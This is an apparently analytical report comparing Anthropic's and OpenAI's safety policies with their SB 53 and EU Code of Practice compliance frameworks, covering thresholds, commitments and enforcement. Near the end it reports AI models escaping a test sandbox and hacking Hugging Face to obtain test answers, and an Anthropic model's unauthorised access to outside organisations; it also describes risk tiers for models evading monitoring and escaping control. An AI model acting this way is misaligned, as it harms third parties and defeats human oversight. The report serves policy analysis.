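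The Code requires every signatory with a model in the most advanced group to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. A model that sent tailored falsehoods to millions of voters could fall within this category but would probably fall outside California's definition, because distorting an election does not by itself cause the deaths, injuries or property damage that SB 53 covers.

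The Code's rules on thresholds are also stricter than SB 53's. For each of the four required risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities and justify how it uses them to keep risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model's capabilities or users bypass its protections. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add protections, reassess the model, and restrict, delay or withdraw it as necessary. SB 53 has no equivalent rule. Under the Code, however, each company still writes its own definition of acceptable risk.

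The Code also sets a partial minimum for security. Companies must plan for insider threats and for outside attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. SB 53 does not specify which attackers a company must be able to stop.

California regulates adherence more directly, because breaking a promise is itself a violation. In Europe, the legal duty comes from the AI Act. A signatory that ignored its framework would depart from the Code and lose its easiest way of showing compliance, but the AI Office would still need to establish a breach of the Act to fine it. The possible fine is much larger than California's $1 million. Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which would be €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover.

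### Signatories and non-signatories

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among its signatories, but does not list Meta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures in a gap analysis. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code.

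A non-signatory therefore has more freedom in how it organises its safety work but less certainty that the AI Office will accept the result. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it would then have to justify its measures as other non-signatories do. The Code is voluntary in a narrower sense than the RSP or the Preparedness Framework, because a company that leaves it still has the legal duties that the Code helps it meet.

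### Enforcement since August 2026

Companies have had to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that time, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models, require protections, impose fines, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It still describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if those are not enough.

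The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted, while the package was still a proposal, that the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Under a separate transition period, general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

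The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with models in the most advanced group received additional questions about their systemic-risk duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

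*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the incidents as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, which reportedly found them insufficient.

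The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover incidents during testing. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, at least for models that companies later release. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and companies must manage systemic risk from then on. The Code also covers decisions about both development and release.

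If the lawyers are right, the AI Office would struggle to penalise a company for breaking a promise about how it contains an unreleased model. California's Attorney General could still enforce that promise if the company had also put it in its SB 53 framework.

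## What Anthropic put in each document

The FCF is Anthropic's SB 53 framework, so California's Attorney General can enforce the promises in it. Anthropic published the FCF in December 2025, becoming the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

### Anthropic's reasons for two documents

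Anthropic addresses SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements" in the FCF, but the RSP can overlap with it. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic writes that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements" but is not designed to be comprehensive. Where legal requirements go beyond the RSP or differ from it, Anthropic plans to cover them "through separate documents".

Anthropic says it keeps the documents separate for focus, because a single policy that satisfied both SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice would have to cover much that it considers less central. Separation also limits the company's legal exposure, but neither the FCF announcement nor the RSP mentions liability as a reason.

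The RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in what a footnote calls its "plain meaning" instead of using SB 53's definition. If a model gave essential help to someone who killed 60 people in a chemical attack, SB 53 would count that as a catastrophe. The RSP's examples, which are threats to human existence or to global systems, are far more severe.

The RSP can also cover dangers that SB 53 leaves out. If AI sped up one country's weapons research enough to upset the global balance of power, this would be a central concern of the RSP, but it would probably fall outside SB 53 until it contributed to deaths, injuries or property damage in a single incident.

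### What the FCF covers

According to Anthropic's announcement, the first version of the FCF covers cyber offense (the use of models to attack computer systems); chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage by AI systems or loss of control over them. The FCF sets out tiers for evaluating models' capabilities in these areas, Anthropic's approach to mitigations, and how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. The announcement does not describe how the FCF deals with outside assessors or internal governance, which SB 53 also requires a framework to address.

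By July 23, 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by the FCF, according to its Transparency Hub. With that addition, the FCF covers all four risks that the EU Code requires signatories to assess. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, so the "other regulatory requirements" probably include the Code.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their safety policies, found that the FCF's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The latest is version 2. The FCF also has a tier for automated research and development. Anthropic aligned this tier with the threshold in RSP 3.4, so the two documents overlap there as well.

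Anthropic publishes the FCF on a portal that limits copying, but Zhu quotes a passage on security from version 2. In it, Anthropic states that its security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness". It lists vulnerability reporting programmes, risk assessments of third parties, incident response rehearsals and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system.

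This statement of current practice can be a promise even without the word "will". Zhu counts such statements among the strongest commitments, because companies use the present tense in policy documents to describe standing practice. If a court agreed, Anthropic would violate its framework by stopping the tests altogether. It would be harder to show that Anthropic tested too rarely, because the passage does not define "regularly".

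The passage is also the closest remaining equivalent to a commitment in version 2.2 of the RSP, which required Anthropic to develop plans for auditing its security programme. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent checks of its threat modeling, sampling of individual controls, and periodic attacks by well-known expert testers. The FCF passage is less detailed, but it has legal force.

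Zhu found that Anthropic's published account of the February 2026 rewrite did not connect the missing audit commitments to the FCF. Anthropic had withdrawn the earlier FCF texts, so Zhu could compare the old RSP only with the July 2026 FCF. That comparison does not show what audit commitments the FCF contained at the time of the rewrite.

### What the RSP covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced the current structure, which centres on a table of four capability thresholds. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry.

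**Known chemical and biological weapons.** As in the 2025 RSP, a model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including filters at least as robust as the original filters. It recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing its weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it.

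**Novel chemical and biological weapons.** This threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The company promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to the worst threats.

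Anthropic recommends that the industry meet a higher standard, which would probably include security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. GovAI describes this level as protection against theft of model weights by state-level adversaries.

**Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** This threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects it to matter first inside major AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic promises to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the level of risk. It recommends that developers also make a strong argument that their systems will not commit such sabotage.

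**Automated research and development.** A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also meets the threshold if automation is plausibly the cause and the speedup seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of progress in one, so if the resources and efficiency behind AI normally grew ninefold in a year, they would have to grow about 81-fold.

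Version 3.4 clarifies that steady or slowing progress does not meet the second test, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work, and systematic checks of how its models behave. It also aims for its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. Under the much more demanding industry recommendation, a developer should be able to argue that neither teams backed by leading states nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could use its models or stolen weights to make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

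Anthropic's summaries of its recent models show how it applies the two weapons thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 as a CB-1 model and found that it did not reach CB-2. Anthropic still went beyond what CB-1 requires by giving the model broader safeguards than the earlier Opus 5 had, including limits on some biology research that could be used for good or harm. It judged Sonnet 5.5 much less able to help develop novel weapons and gave it only the Opus 5 safeguards.

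### The risks that left the RSP

None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, radiological weapons or nuclear weapons. GovAI reports that version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without explanation. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, but the old RSP listed them as a capability under "active assessment".

Anthropic also dropped its commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but did not yet have clear thresholds. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the rewrite. Cyber operations had probably been on that list. If so, the RSP lost its reference to cyber risk and its way of naming a possible danger before Anthropic knew how to measure it.

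GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have come to see the removed risks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This would fit the RSP's high bar, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's later position on cyberattacks. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed legislation that would require developers to test their models for four categories of catastrophic risk, including offensive cyber operations, biological weapons and loss of control (Anthropic, 2026).

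A better explanation may be that Anthropic divided the threats between the two documents. The FCF already covered cyber, radiological and nuclear threats when Anthropic rewrote the RSP two months later, and Anthropic wanted the RSP to stay focused. But the company did not give this as its reason for removing them from the RSP.

GovAI found that version 3.0 did not lower any existing safeguards despite the removal. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that its safeguards restrict both plainly malicious work, such as developing ransomware, and risky work that also has defensive uses, such as looking for software vulnerabilities. Security professionals can apply for access to certain models for legitimate purposes. These restrictions are company practice, and the RSP has no cyber threshold that would require them.

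The RSP contains detailed recommendations for developers whose models could help create new biological weapons, but no threshold or matching recommendation for a model that could carry out a major cyberattack. This omission is awkward because the policy is supposed to express Anthropic's view of best practice.

The RSP has no category for cyber offense, but a hacking incident can still matter under it as evidence of possible misalignment. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from unintended model behavior from "very low" to "low" because newly disclosed incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain.

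Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, covers tests relating to both the RSP and the FCF (Anthropic, 2026). The shorter Transparency Hub summaries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have a section called "RSP Evaluations" and do not mention the FCF.

The Haiku summary instead lists a test of cyber-related requests, such as writing malware, under "Agentic Safety." Anthropic reports that the model refused 84.3 percent of the harmful requests, up from 66.6 percent for Haiku 4.5. A reader of the summary alone could not tell whether Anthropic ran this test under its legal framework.

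### Commitments, goals and recommendations

Only some of the statements in the RSP are promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated what it expects to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

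Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one could lose its ability to do safety research.

| Part of RSP 3.4 | Status |
|---|---|
| Maintaining ASL-3 or stronger protections for chemical and biological risks | Commitment |
| Publishing Risk Reports every three to six months | Commitment |
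| Getting comprehensive outside review of Risk Reports | Goal, with a commitment in certain cases |
| Maintaining and publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap | Commitment |
| Achieving the targets in the Roadmap | Goal |
| Carrying out the planned work for automated research and development | Worded as a commitment, but drawn largely from the Roadmap's goals |
| Meeting the industry-wide standards | Recommendation |
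| Matching competitors' safety measures | Commitment that depends on what competitors do |
| Maintaining internal governance and reporting channels | Commitment |

Risk Reports are the main addition to Anthropic's public reporting because they go beyond the tests in a system card to assess the overall risk and explain why Anthropic considers it justified. GovAI wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier AI company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. It also noted that the information is similar to what companies must give regulators in California and the EU, so the reports may tell the public more than they tell regulators.

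Anthropic commits more firmly to publishing reports than to keeping every safeguard described in them. It promises either to keep its practices in line with its description or to track and report noteworthy changes. It also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the RSP, normally approve each report. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust is an independent body that can elect members of Anthropic's board and whose own members have no financial stake in the company.

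Outside review is mostly a goal, but it becomes mandatory when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from judging Anthropic's conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, which may be public or private.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap contains Anthropic's plans for improving security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic commits to maintaining the roadmap and reporting on progress, but says the goals are not "hard commitments". According to its page of RSP updates, Anthropic had achieved two of the goals by April 2, 2026, by launching its planned "moonshot" research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out.

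Anthropic may revise the Roadmap, but says it will try not to lower goals simply because it cannot meet them. GovAI points out that Anthropic sets these goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It suggests that Anthropic could have made firmer promises without much burden, such as minimum staffing or funding for the work.

The industry-wide recommendations bind Anthropic least. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

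- If Anthropic clearly leads in developing a model past the automated research threshold, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay its own work if necessary.
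- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic decides whether these conditions apply, and it expects that it will often lack the information to be sure. The promises could still influence a major decision if the evidence were clear, but an outsider would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken one.

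### Whether the FCF is the narrower document

In the latest versions, the FCF is not simply narrower than the RSP, even though a compliance document only has to satisfy the law and Anthropic says that the RSP can go beyond it.

| | FCF, version 2 | RSP, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of catastrophic risk | Addresses SB 53's statutory definition | The most severe harms, with no fixed number of victims or amount of damage |
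| Models covered | Anthropic's frontier models | In Risk Reports, all public models and some internal ones |
| Risk categories | Cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| Thresholds | Tiers of capability | Four thresholds based on capability or use |
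| Safeguards | Anthropic's approach to mitigations, including protection of model weights | ASL-3 or stronger protections for chemical and biological risks, with other measures for the remaining thresholds |
| Reports | SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new frontier model | Regular Risk Reports and extra analyses of some models |
| Governance | Covers incident response; SB 53 also requires internal governance | Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Trust oversight, anonymous staff reports and a roughly annual outside review of procedure |

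The FCF covers more kinds of danger, including cyber offense, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation, none of which has a threshold in the RSP. It also has to address much smaller disasters than the RSP does.

The RSP requires Anthropic to explain more, and it covers more beyond the company itself. SB 53 does not require a developer to publish its view of whether a model's benefits justify its risks, or to say what its competitors should do. The RSP may also cover more models, because a Risk Report would have to include even a public model too small to count as a frontier model under SB 53.

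The documents' coverage of internal models is harder to compare. SB 53 requires the FCF to address catastrophic risk from Anthropic's own use of its frontier models. Under the RSP, a Risk Report must cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, that includes any internal model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

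## What OpenAI put in each document

Anthropic published its compliance framework before SB 53 took effect, but OpenAI did not publish the FGF until May 2026. In the meantime, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking a promise in its Preparedness Framework (PF).

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that can carry out long programming tasks, in early February 2026. In the system card, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity under the PF. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but it activated the associated safeguards.

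The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out those safeguards. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI requires strong security controls, protections against misuse before external release, and protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or getting around their controls.

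The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the misalignment protections. It argued that this also broke SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its published framework. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

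In its defence, OpenAI called its policy's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. It interpreted the policy as requiring misalignment protections only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed. These experts included the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI leaders who make recommendations under the PF. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

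Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he did not find the criteria ambiguous. In his view, OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release, and was using ambiguity as an excuse. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

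The group returned to the dispute in a later article by Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher points to page 29 of the system card, where OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the policy's standard, and notes that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous.

The text of the PF mostly supports the critics. In its table of thresholds, the words "in conjunction with" are in the column describing the risk, where OpenAI explains that an autonomous model able to bypass its controls could undermine its handling of every other risk. The column listing the required safeguards has no such condition. In an appendix, OpenAI also treats evidence that a model cannot act autonomously as one way to satisfy the misalignment standard. That option would be largely redundant if the standard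 applied only to autonomous models.

OpenAI's reading is still possible. It makes some sense to require a safeguard only when the risk it addresses is present, and the PF elsewhere lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response to long-range autonomy. The two readings differ most in who has to prove what. If the safeguard applied to every High model, OpenAI would have needed to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, which is hard without a definitive test. A breach would also depend on whether OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale, a term the PF does not define.

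California's Attorney General has not publicly resolved the question. The office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### Which document was binding in February

The Midas Project's legal argument depends on the PF having been OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February 2026. OpenAI's published replies do not settle whether it was. The FGF did not yet exist, and the PF was the obvious candidate because it already covered much of what the law requires. OpenAI also responded to the accusation by defending its reading of the PF, and did not argue that the PF had no legal force. That fits with the PF having been the SB 53 framework, but a company might defend a voluntary policy the same way.

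The answer determines what kind of violation, if any, took place:

- If OpenAI had designated the PF, failing to apply a required safeguard would have broken SB 53 directly, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.
- If it had designated some other document, breaking the PF would not have been a framework violation. The Attorney General could have relied only on a separate rule, such as the ban on misleading statements.
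- If it had published no framework that met the Act's requirements, that failure would itself have been a violation, whatever safeguards the model had.

From May 28, 2026, it is clear which document is OpenAI's framework under California law, because the FGF states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework." There is no evidence that the dispute led OpenAI to write it. OpenAI presented it as an explanation of how its practices fit emerging legal requirements in California and the EU, where the European Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers that August.

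### Harm levels and models covered

OpenAI uses the FGF to comply with both SB 53, for which OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible, and the EU Code of Practice, for which OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible. The table compares the FGF with version 2 of the PF.

| | FGF, May 2026 | PF, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of harm | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
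| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations in California; presumed above 10^25 in the EU | None |
| Main risk categories | Cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels of capability | Three tiers, with none for harmful manipulation | High and Critical |
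| Result of reaching a level | No specific safeguards listed | Specific safeguards, and a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified suitable ones |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered "in some cases" | Covers agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier |

The two documents use very different levels of harm. The FGF's figures are 50 deaths and $1 billion in property damage. In the PF, "severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If those phrases mean at least 2,000 people and at least $200 billion, the PF's figures are at least 40 times the FGF's for deaths and 200 times for damage. An incident that killed 200 people would therefore exceed the FGF's figure for deaths but fall well short of the PF's.

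The PF counts some losses more broadly, however. Its financial figure covers economic damage, which could include lost output as well as damaged property, and the harm need not come from a single incident. A series of cyberattacks that cost businesses $300 billion in lost trade would meet the PF's definition even if each attack did little property damage.

SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, but the FGF's figure of 50 refers only to deaths. An attack that badly injured 60 people without killing anyone would seem to fall short of it. OpenAI closes this gap elsewhere in the document by defining "systemic" risks to include all catastrophic risks under SB 53.

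A lower harm threshold does not always require OpenAI to act sooner. Under the PF, safeguards depend on what a model can do, so OpenAI does not have to predict how many people a particular attack would kill. A model that gave people with basic training meaningful help in making a known chemical weapon would be rated High even if the most likely attack would kill 200 people. The PF's definition of severe harm matters more when OpenAI chooses which dangers the policy covers.

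Whether the FGF covers a model also depends on the compute thresholds. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be above the European threshold and below the Californian one, while a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would ordinarily be below both. The PF could still apply to either model, because it covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards do not address. OpenAI mentions small updates and distilled models (compact models trained to imitate larger ones) if they turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

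### Risk categories and tiers

The FGF includes harmful manipulation, which the PF covered as "persuasion" until OpenAI removed it in April 2025. To become a main category in the PF, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what earlier tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and said it would handle the subject through its product rules and by investigating influence operations, in which people use AI to manipulate public opinion covertly.

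The EU Code requires signatories to assess manipulation, so OpenAI had to address it in its European framework. The FGF says that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. The category is broader than anything in the PF, but OpenAI says little about it that an outsider could check.

The FGF includes radiological and nuclear weapons in the name of a risk category, but the upper two tiers in that category describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. In the PF, it gives the same reason for treating nuclear and radiological capabilities as a subject for research and setting no thresholds for them.

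For biological, chemical and cyber threats, the FGF's second and third tiers largely repeat the PF's High and Critical thresholds. In cyber offense, a model reaches Tier 2 if it substantially helps small organisations by removing obstacles to larger operations, for example by automating entire attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Tier 3 if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out entirely new attacks when given only a general goal.

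Tier 1 covers more ordinary help, such as information that is already public. The PF has no equivalent, because in 2025 OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had not affected how staff carried out the policy.

The documents differ more on loss of control. The FGF's tiers measure how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive people. At Tier 2, a model performs complex, sustained tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of testing. It can also evade monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for risks related to self-improvement.

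The PF treats several of the same dangers only as research topics. These include models that hide their abilities during tests, undermine their safeguards, or copy themselves and resist shutdown. OpenAI has set no High or Critical thresholds for them, though it says it would take them into account when judging other safeguards.

The PF is more exact than the FGF about AI that speeds up AI research. A model is rated High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is rated Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be achieving a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. The FGF mentions self-improvement as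 a source of loss of control but has no comparable measure.

### The missing safeguard

The February dispute centred on protections against misalignment before large-scale internal use, a safeguard OpenAI did not carry over to the FGF. GPT-5.3-Codex would probably be a Tier 2 model for cyber offense, since that tier resembles the PF's High threshold, but the FGF does not require these protections for Tier 2 models. It describes the tiers and gives examples of a model's abilities, without listing protections.

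The FGF also omits the PF's strongest rule. In the PF, OpenAI promises that when a model reaches the Critical threshold, it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The FGF has no equivalent for Tier 3. It allows OpenAI to approve a model for continued development and internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable, which might imply that OpenAI should withhold approval when it is not. An Attorney General would find it much easier to prove a violation of an explicit promise to stop.

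OpenAI may have listed protections for each tier in the full framework that it gives the EU's AI Office, but California's Attorney General could not enforce them under SB 53.

The FGF is stricter than the PF in one respect. The PF lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and find that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The FGF has no such exception, though OpenAI could still consider competitors' models when deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

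### Firm and discretionary wording

The FGF's exact wording matters more than the PF's because the FGF is enforceable in California. The table separates the FGF's firmer statements on several subjects from those that leave the choice to OpenAI.

| Subject | Firmer wording | Discretionary wording |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Covered models undergo a set of automated evaluations before deployment | OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations |
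| Deployment | OpenAI does not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless further measures reduce it sufficiently | OpenAI decides which protections are "appropriate" |
| Justification | OpenAI documents why the risk is acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding | Outside experts contribute "as available and appropriate" |
| Outside experts | None | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
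| Reports | OpenAI records its assessments in a model report and publishes details at launch | For models under the EU AI Act, OpenAI will update a report "as appropriate" if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined |
| Security | OpenAI encrypts model weights and runs models in isolated environments with restricted outbound connections by default | OpenAI may monitor and log how staff receive access to unreleased models |
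| Incidents | OpenAI maintains a response plan and teams to investigate incidents | OpenAI may review an incident afterwards "if needed" |

The promise to run evaluations before deployment is the easiest to check, because an investigator could compare the date of each evaluation with the release date. It would also be easy to check whether the written justification exists. A missing evaluation or justification would be strong evidence of a breach.

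The ban on deploying a model with unacceptable risk is harder to enforce than its firm wording suggests, because OpenAI decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the PF, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept a risk against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, though the board can reverse that decision. If management called a risk acceptable and recorded its reasons, the Attorney General would have to show that the reasons were not genuine or that OpenAI had not followed its own process. The case would be much simpler if management had recorded that the risk was unacceptable and released the model anyway.

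The FGF doesn't commit OpenAI to consulting outside experts, so OpenAI could release every model without doing so and still comply with that part of the document. The PF is slightly firmer. In it, OpenAI says it will work with third parties to evaluate a model when this is "available and feasible", but only if OpenAI decides that the model needs deeper testing. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties, so the FGF's looser wording may well be enough in California.

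### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on July 21. It had been testing the models' hacking abilities, and they had gone looking for the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, and a research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI had left out protections that it uses in its public products so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

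The incident took place less than two months after OpenAI published the FGF and is a useful test of what the document covers. OpenAI applies the FGF's risk processes to models it has deployed externally, and "in some cases" to internal ones when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The FGF covered GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, if it met the legal compute thresholds. It covered the prototype only if the exception for internal models applied. The incident seems to be the kind of event the exception is for, but OpenAI does not define the cases in which it applies.

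It is also uncertain whether OpenAI broke any of the security promises in the FGF. The models were running in an isolated environment with restricted internet access, as called for in the FGF, and they got out by exploiting flaws that OpenAI did not know about. OpenAI may therefore have kept its promise to isolate the models, even though the isolation failed.

The FGF's statement that "environments are continuously monitored" is more awkward for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, acknowledged that the company had not applied its monitoring of model behaviour to every internal run that used tools. OpenAI could answer that the statement refers to ordinary security monitoring, which did eventually raise an alert. That answer is plausible because the statement appears in a passage on information security. A court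 would still have to decide how much OpenAI promised by saying "continuously monitored".

OpenAI also describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan in the FGF, under which staff triage, investigate and escalate possible incidents "as appropriate". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that this process did not work well. One team had seen an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and gaining forbidden internet access as early as late May, but the leaders handling a related security incident in early July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI is now adding clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

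OpenAI's compliance with the FGF may be weakest here, because the FGF says that staff escalate incidents and OpenAI has acknowledged that escalation failed. But the detailed procedures are in the response plan, and the words "as appropriate" leave room for mistakes of judgment. To prove a breach, the Attorney General would probably need the plan and evidence of what the team knew in May.

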